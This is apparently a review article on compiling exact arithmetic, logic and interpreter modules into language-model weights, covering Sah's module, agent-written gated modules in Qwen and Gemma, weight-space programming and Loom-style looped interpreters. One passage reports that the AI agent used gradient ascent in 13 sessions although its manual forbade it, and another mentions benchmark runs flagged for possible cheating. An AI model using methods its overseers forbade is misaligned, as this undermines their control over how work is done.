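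| | Granite | Granite with module | Qwen | Qwen with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number in the reply is correct | 15.7% | 97.1% | 47.3% | 99.5% |
| Digits from the module itself are correct | – | 99.2% | – | 100% |
| Correct in mid-sentence, and the sentence continues (50 cases) | 26% | 98% | 42% | 100% |
| GSM8K word problems (1,319) | 73.2% | 74.2% | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Five reasoning tests together (4,392 questions) | 56.5% | 56.9% | 66.1% | 66.4% |

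The language tests show no measurable damage. Sah fixed the questions and the largest acceptable losses in advance, and both models stayed within the limits on all 14 comparisons. Perplexity was unchanged to two decimal places. But the modified models' outputs are not identical to the originals'. When the two versions of Granite each continued 80 prompts for 48 tokens, only half of the continuations matched word for word, compared with 78% for Qwen. The KL divergence between the two versions of Granite is about 0.0017 on a sample of 30 documents. A control with empty extra entries gives the same figure, so the difference probably comes from rounding in the rescaled normalisation rather than from the arithmetic.

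The small gains on word problems are unsurprising, because these problems mostly test whether a model picks the right calculations, which a module can't do for it.

The ablations remove one element at a time and use a separate set of sums, on which the unmodified hosts do better. The table also gives scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Version | Granite: sums | Granite: science | Qwen: sums | Qwen: science |
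|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified host | 24.7% | 77.3% | 73.7% | 93.0% |
| Complete module | 96.7% | 76.7% | 99.7% | 92.7% |
| Extra width with no module | 24.7% | 77.7% | 73.3% | 92.7% |
| One gain instead of the ladder | 8.3% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 91.5% |
| Only positive weights in RoPE | 15.0% | 75.5% | – | – |
| Recurrent memory left on | – | – | 51.1% | 92.0% |
| No √(d/(d + K)) rescaling | 92.2% | 57.5% | 50.0% | 38.5% |

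The ladder and the routing between tokens are essential for the sums, and the rescaling is essential for the host. Sah reports that removing any of five techniques does harm, but removing the pairing of multipliers in Qwen does only slight harm. Without the pairing, digit scores shifted by 0.014, and the model still answered all 150 sums in a separate test correctly.

LoRA reached 42.2% on Granite and 61.7% on Qwen after training on 12,800 examples. When a sum appeared mid-sentence, it often produced the right number but never continued the sentence fluently. This LoRA is a weak baseline because it left Qwen worse at sums than the unmodified model, which scored 73.7%. Rivadeneira Quintero's LoRA, which had twice as many examples and only addition to learn, did much better on the lengths it had trained on, so a better-tuned LoRA might well close much of the gap on short sums.

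The gate stayed shut on all 10,400 prompts outside the domain, which included news, clinical abstracts, program code, dates and algebra. These prompts were chosen rather than randomly sampled from real use. With a random sample, the same result would put the rate of false openings below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. An earlier version of the Granite module had opened on all 50 prompts in which only the first number had a dollar sign. Without the guards that detect such near misses, false openings rose to 27% of an adversarial test set in Granite and 36% in Qwen.

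### Right answers in the wrong tokens

Granite's vocabulary has single tokens for all numbers of one to three digits, so it normally reads and writes 64 as one token and 1245 as "1" followed by "245". An early version of the module printed every digit as a separate token. With that version, Granite's accuracy on the first 60 GSM8K problems fell from 68.3% to 36.7%. It missed 19 problems it had previously solved and solved no new ones.

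Sah traced all 19 problems and found that in 18 the module had computed the right number but Granite did not use it correctly. In five cases Granite inserted a decimal point, turning "6", "4" into 6.4. In nine it copied the wrong stretch of digits, turning 25 into 225 or taking only the 8 of 80. In the other four it rejected correct results, as in "5 * 250 = 1250? Wait, that's wrong". In the remaining problem the module never opened, and slight rounding differences had changed Granite's own reasoning.

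To confirm the cause, Sah gave the unmodified Granite the same text with the last number split into tokens in different ways. Given "1", "2", "4", "5", it tried to divide 1.2.4.5 by 15. Given "1", "245", it correctly got 83. The fault was in the interface: the module's output was numerically right, but it was split in a way that rarely appeared in Granite's training data. Qwen did not have this problem because it always splits numbers into single digits.

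The final version prints tokens of up to three digits, in the grouping Granite expects. It solved 70% of the 60 problems, including 18 of the 19 lost ones. However, the fix lowered the share of correct first numbers on bare sums from 99.4% to 97.1%. For example, the module prints 5227 after "5284 + -57=" and shuts its gate, but Granite sometimes then adds "84" from the prompt, giving 522784. All seven of Qwen's errors on single-digit output also came from extra digits. For "10+ -8=", the module printed 2 and Qwen added a 0. These errors are rarer when the sum is surrounded by text, because a full stop or a word is then more likely to come next than another digit.

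### Which number formats carry a proof

The theorems about ratios hold for exact real numbers, but hardware rounds numbers. Language models usually run in BF16. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes this 16-bit format as having eight bits for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Between 64 and 128, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.5. FP32 uses 32 bits and has much finer spacing.

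Thresholds for carries lie halfway between whole numbers, so a decision is safe if the rounding error stays below 0.5. Sah derives worst-case errors for column sums of up to 81:

| Format | Worst-case error at 81 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.15 | Proved |
| FP32 arithmetic with weights stored in BF16 | 0.24 | Proved |
| TF32, a shorter format on Nvidia chips | 0.31 | Proved, for sums up to 133 |
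| BF16 | 1.43 or more | Proved only up to 28; above that, observed to work most of the time |
| FP16 | – | Observed to work once the largest weights are capped |

FP16 needs the cap because its largest number is 65,504. The module shuts its gates with a weight of about two million, which becomes infinite in FP16 and produces invalid results. In any format, compiler settings that trade exactness for speed can also keep a closed gate from being exactly zero.

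Rounding in BF16 caused the early Granite module to get five of the 1,200 arithmetic problems wrong, all of them multiplications. For −348 × 29, it gave −9082 instead of −10092 because one wrong carry affected the next columns. It got all five right in FP32. Qwen's module made no such errors, probably because it reads numbers one digit at a time and so works with smaller values.

A good BF16 result on one machine may not carry over to another. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models on different graphics cards and with different batch sizes, always choosing the most likely token. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and this variation almost vanished in FP32. Results vary because each addition is rounded, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. The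 Granite module shows a small effect of this type. Loaded from the same file, it computed 600 of 600 sums correctly on an Apple computer and 598 on an Nvidia A100.

Sah recommends running only the module in FP32, while the host uses BF16 or even coarser weights. The carry bound then applies, but the model runs more slowly. Granite takes 215 milliseconds instead of 96 to process a 2,048-token prompt, and Qwen takes 525 instead of 291.

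Even in FP32, the rounding proof covers only one carry decision, not the whole circuit. A proof for the complete module would also have to show that it locates the numbers in the input correctly, that errors stay small through about thirty layers, and that it outputs the right tokens. Sah gives no such proof, and the paper's scripts check constants and examples, not the proofs. About four trillion pairs of signed six-digit numbers are possible, so a perfect score on 1,200 sums leaves nearly all of them untested.

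### What the domain excludes

The modules work only on a single operation between two whole numbers, followed by an equals sign. "What is 47 + 85?" therefore gets no help unless the host first writes out "47 + 85 =". The domain excludes:

- numbers with more than six digits, decimals and numbers with commas, such as 12,345
- products whose factors have more than seven digits between them
- chains such as 2 + 3 × 4, brackets, algebra and division
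- sums with currency signs or units
- some unspaced forms, such as "888+-25=", where the tokeniser merges the two signs

Some of these are common in ordinary text. In one word problem, for instance, Granite wrote its sums with dollar signs, so the module left them to the host. The Granite module also answered only 23 of 32 sums correctly, even in FP32, when the sum stood at the very start of the input without the usual marker token before it. The first token's activations are then so large that normalisation shrinks the module's marks below their thresholds. In the case that Sah traced, "99939-3=", the module's gate stayed shut and it didn't print a wrong number.

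A separate eight-layer circuit divided all 10,000 random pairs correctly in FP32, but only 73.9% of them in TF32 and 56.1% in BF16, so the carry bounds for TF32 are little guide to how other operations will perform.

A small enough domain needs no rounding proof because one can test every input. With the same building blocks, Sah compiled a module for logical formulas with three true-or-false values, such as "True AND NOT False OR True". Both hosts answered all 576 such formulas correctly in each of three prompt formats. Adding the module to Google's Gemma 4 E4B was harder because the model's later layers reuse attention data from earlier ones, which overwrote the module's own data. Accuracy fell to 48%, with false openings on 30 of 60 unrelated prompts. Moving the module to earlier layers and adjusting it to Gemma's extra scaling steps raised accuracy to 64 out of 64. Nobody has yet compiled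 the full arithmetic module into Gemma.

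## Modules that an AI agent writes into existing layers

Sah's compiler derives every weight from a formula and widens the host to make room for the module. Rivadeneira Quintero instead had an AI agent examine each host, design a circuit to suit it, and add the circuit to the host's existing layers. The evidence that the agent's modules work comes from tests, not proofs. The experiments belong to weight-space programming, a line of research that was only weeks old at the time.

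### Weight-space programming

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) coined the term "weight-space programming" for the use of language models to read and write other networks' weights without training those networks. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. Astra found that the small model often repeated itself endlessly, and changed 0.016% of its weights to stop this. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

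Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. The share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, improved only from 6.8% to at most 7.7% when Astra tried to edit it. Takehi and colleagues made only one attempt for each budget of trial runs, and the Qwen model reached just 14.1% with 25 trial runs instead of 50.

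The repair doesn't seem to need a language model either. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, replaced Astra's eight hours of work with two standard optimisation problems that each took about a minute, and changed an eighth as many weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the announcement conflated two techniques. Astra worked on the raw numbers without tools in some experiments, but it wrote Python programs to repair Qwen.

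Astra's game-playing networks are closer to compiled modules. For the video game Breakout, Astra devised a rule (work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and turned it into weights. The resulting network scored 517 points, against 25 for one that Takehi and colleagues had trained. Maier wanted to see the same rule written as ordinary code. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) compared networks with code on 20 unpublished games. Networks written by the best language model, all of one fixed design, succeeded in 56% of attempts at unseen levels, while Python programs written by the four strongest models succeeded in 97–100%.

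Editing a trained language model also gives erratic results. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Astra made 16 attempts to edit Qwen3.5, across seven tests and two model sizes. Three attempts used the same model and mathematics test. One changed 1,023 weights and gained 29.5 percentage points on unseen problems, one changed about a million and gained 5.0, and one changed about two million and gained 27.3. In six of the 16 attempts, Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm an improvement.

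Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set five models up to 42 tasks with strict limits on running the networks. The two best models scored above 0.8 out of 1 at writing networks from nothing, but none came close to a trained repair of a language model. Nor could they reliably distinguish a skill that something in the weights was blocking from a skill the network had never learned. On that task the three Claude models scored about 0.49, roughly what guessing would give. (All these scores are lower bounds, because runs flagged for possible cheating count as zero until someone reviews them.)

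Some edits do seem to give the model a new skill. Moreira and Lumburovska (2026), in *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, report that two of eleven agents closed more than 90% of the gap to a perfect score in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that is rare in language models' training data. Their best agent averaged 51 out of 100 over all the scored tasks. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, then used four fixed formulas and no language model to score 81 on Moreira and Lumburovska's public editing tasks, where their best agent scored 76.

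It was unclear whether an agent could give a model an ability that the model lacks even with help in its prompt. Rivadeneira Quintero tested this by adding new weights without changing the existing ones.

### Gated groups

The agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5. It could add groups of attention heads or feed-forward units (neurons) to any layer of the host. If x is the residual stream, a layer with one added group computes

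`host(x) + g(x) · M(x)`

where M is the group and g is its gate. The gate is a product of simple functions of x, such as a step function that gives 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. If any factor is 0, the whole product is 0 and the group adds exactly nothing. Sah had to get this zero from the host's own activation function by making a number too small to represent. Here the zero is part of the layer's code, so the model needs a custom file to run. The file is the same for every task within each of the study's two stages, and everything specific to a task is in the weights.

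Of the 9,247 groups in the finished modules, 9,211 have a gate. Groups that need exact arithmetic compute in 64-bit numbers and round once when they write to the 32-bit residual stream. Of the 55 finished modules, 54 leave the host's original weights unchanged.

In each session the agent read the host's weights and activations, designed a circuit in Python, simulated it, installed it and measured the result. It could read weights freely but had only 50 passes, each running the model on up to 512 prompts. It could see practice problems with numbers of up to 12 digits for addition and up to 6 for multiplication. It could also use one pass to learn its accuracy at each length on a hidden validation set, but it never saw those problems.

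The agent also had a manual, compiled from earlier development sessions, that explained, for example, how to build an exact gate. For multiplication and two of the reasoning tasks, the manual included a working algorithm and suitable trigger positions. The official sessions on these tasks therefore show only that a fresh agent can carry out a documented design. For two other tasks, the manual stated only what the module had to compute, and the agent designed the circuits on its own.

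The method does not use backpropagation, the procedure that works out during training how each weight affects the error, but it sometimes involves numerical fitting. A separate audit of how each session arrived at its weights found that the agent had tuned some constants with a small numerical search in 21 of 55 sessions. In 13 of them, it had used gradient ascent, which the manual forbade. These searches adjusted things like the shape of an attention pattern. None fitted weights to the answers of practice problems, so Rivadeneira Quintero counted all the sessions.

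### How one module adds

One of the addition modules for Qwen2.5-1.5B consists of 330 neurons and 90 attention heads in six layers. It answers prompts of the form "What is a + b? Reply with only the final number.", where a and b have the same number of digits. The host reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. The module computes only at the marker that opens the host's reply and at the digits of the answer, and its heads attend to the prompt from those positions.

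For the sum 365 + 637, a head at the marker first checks that the word "Reply" is exactly the expected distance back. If the wording after the sum were different, "Reply" would be in a different position and the gate would stay shut.

Other heads then measure the length of the numbers, n, which is 3 here. The module needs n to line up the columns, because two digits in the same column, such as the 3 of 365 and the 6 of 637, are n tokens plus a constant apart. The module stores n as a set of rotation angles, the form in which the host already encodes positions. In the next layer, heads rotate their queries by these angles, so they attend further back when the numbers are longer. They fetch the two digits of the column that the model is about to write.

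The carries are the hard part, because a language model writes from left to right while carries travel from right to left. The first digit of 1002 is a 1 only because of the units column, which the model will write last. The module therefore classifies every column in a window to the right of the current one. A column generates a carry (G) if its digits sum to 10 or more, and propagates one (P) if they sum to exactly 9, since a carry from the right then makes 10. Counting columns from the right, the carry into column i is

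`c_i = G_(i−1) or (P_(i−1) and G_(i−2)) or (P_(i−1) and P_(i−2) and G_(i−3)) or …`

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 and 6 | 6 and 3 | 5 and 7 |
| Sum | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Effect | propagates | propagates | generates |
| Carry in | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit written | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The carry from the hundreds column gives the leading 1. The window has a fixed width, so a long enough run of columns that sum to 9 can make these modules fail. The last layer adds the two digits and the carry, subtracts 10 if the sum is 10 or more, and raises the score of the resulting digit as the next token.

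This algorithm works for numbers of any length that fits in the context window, so testing it on numbers longer than 12 digits mostly tests its interface with the host. The agent had used short examples to work out how the host represents positions, and the attention heads it wrote had to find the right digits in prompts much longer than any the agent had run.

### The sealed tests

Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the test problems, the success rules and the wording of the conclusions before the first session of each stage, and stored hashes of the files so that later changes could be detected. Addition had ten sessions. The second stage had 50, five for each of five tasks in each of two hosts, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-it. For abilities the host lacked, success usually meant scoring at least 90% in three of the five sessions. Failed sessions counted as zero. In the second stage, a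 frozen program rebuilt each finished module on another machine and ran the final test on it once.

The record is unusually open about departures from the plan, including about 30 dated amendments and three accidents that revealed parts of the final results. The rule for choosing which modules to combine was set after the first accident, and one of the modules it selected for Qwen was the one whose partial score had been visible. That module tied with three others on validation, so the choice probably made little difference.

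The published results for the task of tracking objects as people swap them need a bigger qualification, because they come from a second round of ten sessions. After the first ten, a development module that had been perfect on its own practice variations scored only 25–31% on reworded problems. Rivadeneira Quintero then reclassified all ten sessions as development, added a warning about sentence structure to the manual, and ran the second round.

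### What the modules achieved

The unmodified 1.5B host, working step by step, solved 15% of a small sample of 15-digit sums and none with 20 digits, while all ten addition modules scored 100% on sums of up to 30 digits. One agent revised its module after learning that it scored 14% at 20 digits and 0% at 24 on the hidden validation set, so the validation scores were part of the design process.

The multiplication modules from all ten sessions scored 100% on numbers with up to 20 digits, at the lengths where the host had been unable to multiply, even though the agent had run nothing longer than 6 digits. One of the Qwen modules uses 100 heads and 6,252 neurons in the first 12 of the host's 28 layers.

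The other tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. They are to track three, five or seven objects as they are swapped, and to determine whether someone in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is honest, whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start, and whether a logical expression is true. The table shows average accuracy on new problems and, after the arrow, on reworded ones. It leaves out sessions that produced no module.

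| Accuracy (%) | Qwen module | Qwen LoRA | Gemma module | Gemma LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking seven objects | 99.2 → 92.7 | 80.9 → 28.5 | 99.2 → 99.7 | 15.6 → 12.9 |
| Truth-tellers and liars | 100 → 100 | 99.9 → 55.8 | 100 → 99.4 | 100 → 53.6 |
| Steps and turns | 100 → 100 | 95.1 → 76.2 | 100 → 91.7 | 92.3 → 77.1 |
| Logical expressions | 100 → 100 | 99.3 → 97.3 | 100 → 100 | 98.3 → 95.8 |
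| Multiplication, 13–20 digits | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.4 |

LoRA often matched the modules on familiar wording but did much worse on new wording and longer numbers. It also changed the host model more. On Wikipedia text, its KL divergence from the unmodified model was 0.13 in Qwen and 1.18 in Gemma. Both methods got 25,600 examples, the number that fits into 50 passes. But the agent also had a manual, which sometimes included the algorithm, and a typical second-stage session took 4.5 hours. LoRA had to find a method from the examples alone. Rivadeneira Quintero acknowledges that other training methods extend better to long numbers.

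Rivadeneira Quintero then combined several modules in one model. The Qwen model's score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 19.95 to 41.05, above the 35.01 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has over four times as many weights. Gemma's score rose from 10.25 to 32.86. The benchmark score is the average of 24 subtask scores, each rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. The modules cover six of these subtasks, on which the unmodified Qwen averaged about 14.5. Raising all six to 100 adds 85.5 × 6/24, or about 21 points, which accounts for essentially the whole gain. Scores on the other 18 subtasks didn't change, so the smaller model did not become better at reasoning than the larger one.

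The combined models gave the same answers as the unmodified hosts on 15,845 questions from five other tests, and the KL divergence between them on Wikipedia text was exactly 0. Both comparisons use 32-bit versions of the hosts, because the modules need that precision. The developers released the hosts in the 16-bit format BF16, and switching to 32 bits alone changes the most likely next token at about 2.4% of positions in Qwen and 1.7% in Gemma. Replacing a released model with a combined one would therefore change some outputs, mainly because of the number format.

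The addition modules would help less with ordinary arithmetic. They respond only to their own prompt. Rivadeneira Quintero gave Qwen a perfect external calculator for sums and differences to estimate what a better-connected adder could achieve. Accuracy on word problems with large numbers rose from 23.5% to 28.25%, just short of the preset target of a five-point gain.

*Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes a second set of agent-written modules that stay off until needed, including a calculator, a mistake detector and a memory that lets the model retry a problem. The modules raised the BIG-Bench Hard score of Qwen3-0.6B-Base from 41% to 55%.

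### Failed sessions and side effects

Five of the 50 second-stage sessions ended without a module. Two were for tracking objects in Gemma, two for logical expressions in Qwen and one for steps and turns in Qwen. All five hit a 12-hour limit after using only 10 to 19 of their 50 passes. These failures lower some headline results considerably. Gemma's average for tracking three objects is 59.9% with the two failures counted as zero, but 99.8% across the three finished modules.

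Four of the 45 finished modules disturbed the host more than the rules allowed. One of them, a steps-and-turns module in Gemma, changed the most likely next token at 44 of every 10,000 positions in Wikipedia text, when the limit was one, but it passed all 23 other benchmark tests. A multiplication module in Gemma had a KL divergence of exactly 0 on Wikipedia text but lowered the host's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 2.2 points. A gate that reacts to the wording of requests would rarely open on Wikipedia articles, because they contain few instructions.

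None of these four modules is in a combined model. Only one of them changes an original weight matrix, and its side effects on the benchmarks are unknown because the comparison had no valid reference.

### New wording

When the problems were reworded, 29 of the 35 reasoning modules stayed at 100% on every subtask, and the worst fell to 76.8% on tracking seven objects. But the agents in the second round had information about the kinds of rewording in the test, though they never saw the test sentences. Nobody has tested the modules on wording that people chose freely.

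Average scores can hide near-chance accuracy on one type of problem. Gemma's combined model scored 78.3% on reworded steps-and-turns problems. It scored 100% when the walker always faced forward but only 57.7% when the walker turned, where guessing yes or no would give about 50%. The same model scored 100% on both types in the original wording, so the interface most likely misread the new phrases for turning.

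### Modules that would not combine

Modules in one host share its residual stream, so each can interfere with the others. In a development session, one module's gate opened at every line break and broke the object-tracking module. Rivadeneira Quintero then introduced a rule that a new module may join a combined model only if no answer changes on the practice problems of any module in it, including the new one.

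Five modules passed in Qwen, but only four passed in Gemma, because none of the multiplication modules worked alongside the object-tracking module. Each multiplication module had been perfect alone, but when the two were combined, either the multiplication module lost some of its correct answers or the tracking module's answers changed.

Tracr avoids such conflicts by giving every variable its own directions in the residual stream, and Sah's module has new entries reserved for it. Modules in existing layers have neither protection, and their gates help only if no two open on the same text. The practice-set rule detects conflicts on problems in the practice set but cannot rule them out on others. It also takes more work as modules are added, because any pair might interfere, and the number of pairs grows from 45 with ten modules to 4,950 with a hundred.

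### Why these modules are not compiled

Rivadeneira Quintero describes the modules as neither compiled nor trained. A compiler follows one procedure for every program, so a single proof about that procedure can cover everything the compiler produces. The agent followed no fixed procedure, and its ten addition modules range from 248 to 6,358 neurons and from 55 to 189 attention heads, although they all do the same job. A proof about one module would not cover the others, and none of them has a proof.

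The final tests ran on certain Nvidia graphics cards with a fixed version of the software, and Rivadeneira Quintero makes no claims for other systems. On an Apple laptop, three of the five Qwen multiplication modules had no effect on a sample problem, and the model printed the same wrong answer it gives without a module.

Weights written by an agent can still be verified. *Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights* (2026) describes a method by Gross in which a language model writes the weights of a small decision-making network. A model checker, a program that tests whether a mathematical model of a system meets a formal requirement, then checks the network. The language model revises the weights until the requirement is met or the rounds run out. Doing the same for a grafted adder would require a formal description of every input the host might pass to it.

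## Compiling a whole processor into the weights

An addition module can only add, and a module for any other job needs new weights and a new proof. A processor avoids this because its circuits stay the same and each new task only needs a new program. A transformer can work the same way if its weights hold an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs. The program to run is then part of the input. If engineers proved the interpreter correct once, any program they verified separately would run correctly on it.

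### One instruction in a loop

The design goes back to Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*. Their machine has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which names three addresses, a, b and c:

```
mem[b] = mem[b] - mem[a]
if mem[b] <= 0, go to instruction c; otherwise go to the next one
```

With unlimited memory, this instruction is enough to write any computer program. To add x to y, for example, a program subtracts x from a slot containing zero, which gives −x, and then subtracts that from y.

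The input consists of a scratchpad, a memory and the list of instructions. One pass through nine layers executes one instruction, and the output becomes the next input. This loop lets a fixed number of layers run a program of any length that fits in the input. *ALTA* (2024) reduced this to three layers per instruction and allowed programs to rewrite their own instructions as they run. Such programs are harder to verify, because the instructions that run may differ from those in the proof.

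### Tracing an addition through Loom

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends the looped design to 22 types of instruction in eight layers, with every weight computed by formula. A compiler translates a subset of the C programming language into these instructions. The programs include a Sudoku solver with 284 instructions and a playable game of Snake. An Nvidia RTX 4080 graphics card takes about 10 milliseconds per instruction, so one frame of Snake, which uses about 84 instructions, takes about 0.8 seconds.

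In the standard version, the machine's state is a table with 1,024 columns. The first 32 are the scratchpad, the next 64 hold one 8-bit number each, and the other 928 hold one instruction each. Numbers and addresses are in binary, with +1 for a one and −1 for a zero. Suppose column 40 holds 47, column 41 holds 85, and column 100 holds the instruction to add column 41 to column 40. The eight layers then do the following:

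1. An attention head compares the program counter, which holds the address 100, with the address of every column, and copies the matching instruction to the scratchpad.
2. Further heads fetch 47 and 85. The feed-forward part recognises the code for addition and changes 85 to −85.
3. The feed-forward part rounds every entry of the two numbers to exactly +1 or −1.
4. The machine computes 47 − (−85).
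5. A head writes the result to column 40.
6. The machine computes the next address, 101, and whether the instruction calls for a jump.
7. Addition never jumps, so the program counter becomes 101.
8. The machine rounds the memory and the program counter to exact values again.

The first layer compares addresses reliably. Addresses have ten binary digits, so the matching address scores 10, and an address that differs in one digit scores 8. The machine multiplies scores by 10 before the softmax, so an address that differs in one digit gets about two billionths of the weight of the match.

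All 22 instructions share the subtraction in layer 4, and Turkcan proves that it is correct for every pair of inputs. For a binary digit with place value P, the layer computes D, the difference between the two numbers counting only that digit and those to its right. The digit of the result is 1 if D is between −P and −1 or is at least P, and 0 otherwise. The layer can test such boundaries exactly because, for a whole number D,

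`ReLU(D + 1) − ReLU(D)`

is 1 if D is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.) In the example, the machine stores −85 as the bit pattern for 171. At the leftmost digit, P is 128 and D is 47 − 171 = −124, so the digit is 1.

The machine computes 47 + 85 as −124. Its 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127, with a leftmost 1 marking a negative number, so 132 doesn't fit and wraps around. The machine has executed the instruction as defined. The error is in the program, which should have used more than one memory slot per number.

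The rounding in layer 8 matters for proofs about long runs. If every pass starts and ends with exact values, a proof that one pass is correct extends by induction to any number of passes. Otherwise small errors would add up, as they do over repeated calls to a module. *Can You Train a Computer?*, a post by dimitrisp, describes a SUBLEQ machine with trained weights. It runs programs that were not in its training data with over 99.5% accuracy, which is impressive for a trained network but poor for a processor.

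Loom does not yet have a proof for a complete pass. Turkcan proved the subtraction and also checked it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers, but the evidence for the other layers is 111 tests, all of which the machine passed. Some instructions also rely on assumptions. For example, FIND returns the address of a given value in memory, but if the value occurs twice, the machine averages the two addresses and returns an invalid address. The compiler assumes the value won't occur twice but doesn't check.

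### Percepta's interpreter

Loom overwrites its memory, whereas a language model can only append tokens to its text. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes an interpreter that the company Percepta built to work within this constraint. It runs WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that existing compilers can translate C into. The network reads the program as tokens, then writes a record of the run, also as tokens.

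WebAssembly keeps its working numbers in a stack, or pile. To compute 3 + 5, the program puts 3 on the stack, then 5, and then runs an add instruction, which replaces the top two numbers with their sum. The record contains 3, 5 and 8, and the change in the stack's height at each step (+1, +1 and −1).

The network computes the current stack height from earlier changes instead of storing it. An attention head that gives equal weight to all earlier steps obtains the average change in height, and multiplying by the number of steps gives the total. After the two pushes, the average is 1 and the height is 2. The network tracks its place in the program the same way. Each instruction becomes a few lookups in the record followed by a small calculation on the results, and takes at most five tokens.

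To look up the value stored at address i, a head needs a score that is highest for exactly that address. If each stored value has the key (2j, −j²), where j is its address, and the query is (i, 1), the score is

`2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²`

which is largest when j equals i. For address 5, the scores at addresses 4, 5 and 6 are 24, 25 and 24. (An online copy of the post lacks the minus sign, but the method needs it.)

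Lookups are fast because each key has two numbers, which makes it a point in a plane. The highest-scoring point always lies on the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band would make around all the points. Software can keep the points on the hull in order and search them by repeated halving, so a lookup among a million points takes around 20 comparisons, whereas ordinary attention would compute a million scores. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, in runs of millions of steps. The network used a compiled Sudoku solver to solve a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes.

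Accounts differ on whether Percepta compiled or trained the weights. In its post, Percepta writes both that the model "learns an interpreter" and that Percepta built "compilation machinery" to generate the weights. Turkcan's project page for *Loom* lists the method as unspecified. Percepta very likely compiled the weights and used "learns" loosely, since it mentions compilation machinery and has also published code under the description "Compile programs directly into transformer weights".

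Tzamos also states that if the compiled Sudoku solver is correct, the transformer's execution of it is correct too. That would follow from a proof that the interpreter is correct, but the post doesn't include one.

### Processors and networks inside Qwen

Neither Loom nor Percepta's interpreter can hold a conversation. The layers of Percepta's network have only about 64,000 weights, and Tzamos suggests pairing such a network with a general model as a later step. Divyansh Agrawal's Qwenputer (2026) instead puts a processor inside a working language model. Qwenputer adds layers to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B that act as a 32-bit processor for RISC-V, a widely used open instruction set, according to *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026). Agrawal's QwenPU adds a unit for calculations on whole vectors, and can run a tiny language model, stories260K, as a C program.

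Running one network as a program inside another is slow because each token the host processes advances the program only a little. QwenPU needs about 53,000 host tokens to produce one token of the story, or about 25,000 per character. Chawla and Dhiman therefore compiled a small story-writing network directly into a host, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and got one character per host token. A host token takes a different amount of computation in each system, so the speedup isn't 25,000-fold.

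The host computes in BF16, which can represent every whole number from −256 to 256 but only some outside that range. Chawla and Dhiman trained the story writer under limits that avoid these gaps. Each hidden unit outputs 1 if a sum of whole numbers reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the possible values of the sum span at most 511. The compiler can then build the unit from two ReLUs, as in Loom's subtraction layer, and choose the direction of the test so that no intermediate value exceeds 256.

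The restrictions make the story writer worse at predicting text. It scores 1.145 bits per character on unseen stories, compared with 0.894 for stories260K (lower is better), and it loses track of a story's characters within a few sentences. Strictly, the story writer isn't a compiled module, because its weights came from data. Its specification is a whole-number version of the same trained network, so exactness here means reproducing that version's output, regardless of the quality of the stories. The merged model did this in test runs of 300 characters.

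The 40 compiled layers come before the host's own 24. On ordinary text, the compiled layers add exactly zero. While a story is being written, each character is a special token, and a flag makes the host's layers add zero. On 16 prompts, the KL divergence from the original host averaged 0.0007, and 15 of the 16 continuations were identical. The compiled layers make the model much larger. It takes up 18.1 GB, whereas 0.8 billion weights in BF16 need about 1.6 GB.

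A program outside the model decides when to call the story writer. It prompts the host with a question about whether the user wants a story, then compares the host's scores for "yes" and "no". If "yes" scores higher, the host writes an opening sentence and the compiled layers continue. The decision was correct for 56 of 60 messages, including all 30 story requests. The four errors were "yes" decisions on requests for a haiku, a limerick and the history of the Eiffel Tower, and on a question about a story the user had already read.

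| System | What the weights execute | Cost | Language ability in the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giannou and colleagues | One instruction, SUBLEQ | Nine layers per instruction | No |
| Loom | 22 instructions | Eight layers per instruction | No |
| Percepta | WebAssembly | At most five tokens per instruction | No |
| QwenPU | RISC-V with a vector unit | About 25,000 host tokens per character of a story | Yes, Qwen3.5-4B |
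| LM² | One fixed story-writing network | One host token per character | Yes, Qwen3.5-0.8B |

### What a proof of the interpreter leaves open

Suppose that someone has proved an entire interpreter correct. For every valid program p and input x, its output is then what the rules of the instruction set prescribe. Suppose also that p provably meets a specification S under those rules. The two proofs combine:

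`output = rules(p, x)` and `rules(p, x) = S(x)` give `output = S(x)`

Each proof can be reused. Adding a new program requires no further proof about neural networks, and existing proofs about programs still hold when a new interpreter implements the same instruction set. This takes much less proof work than Rivadeneira Quintero's modules, which would each need a separate proof.

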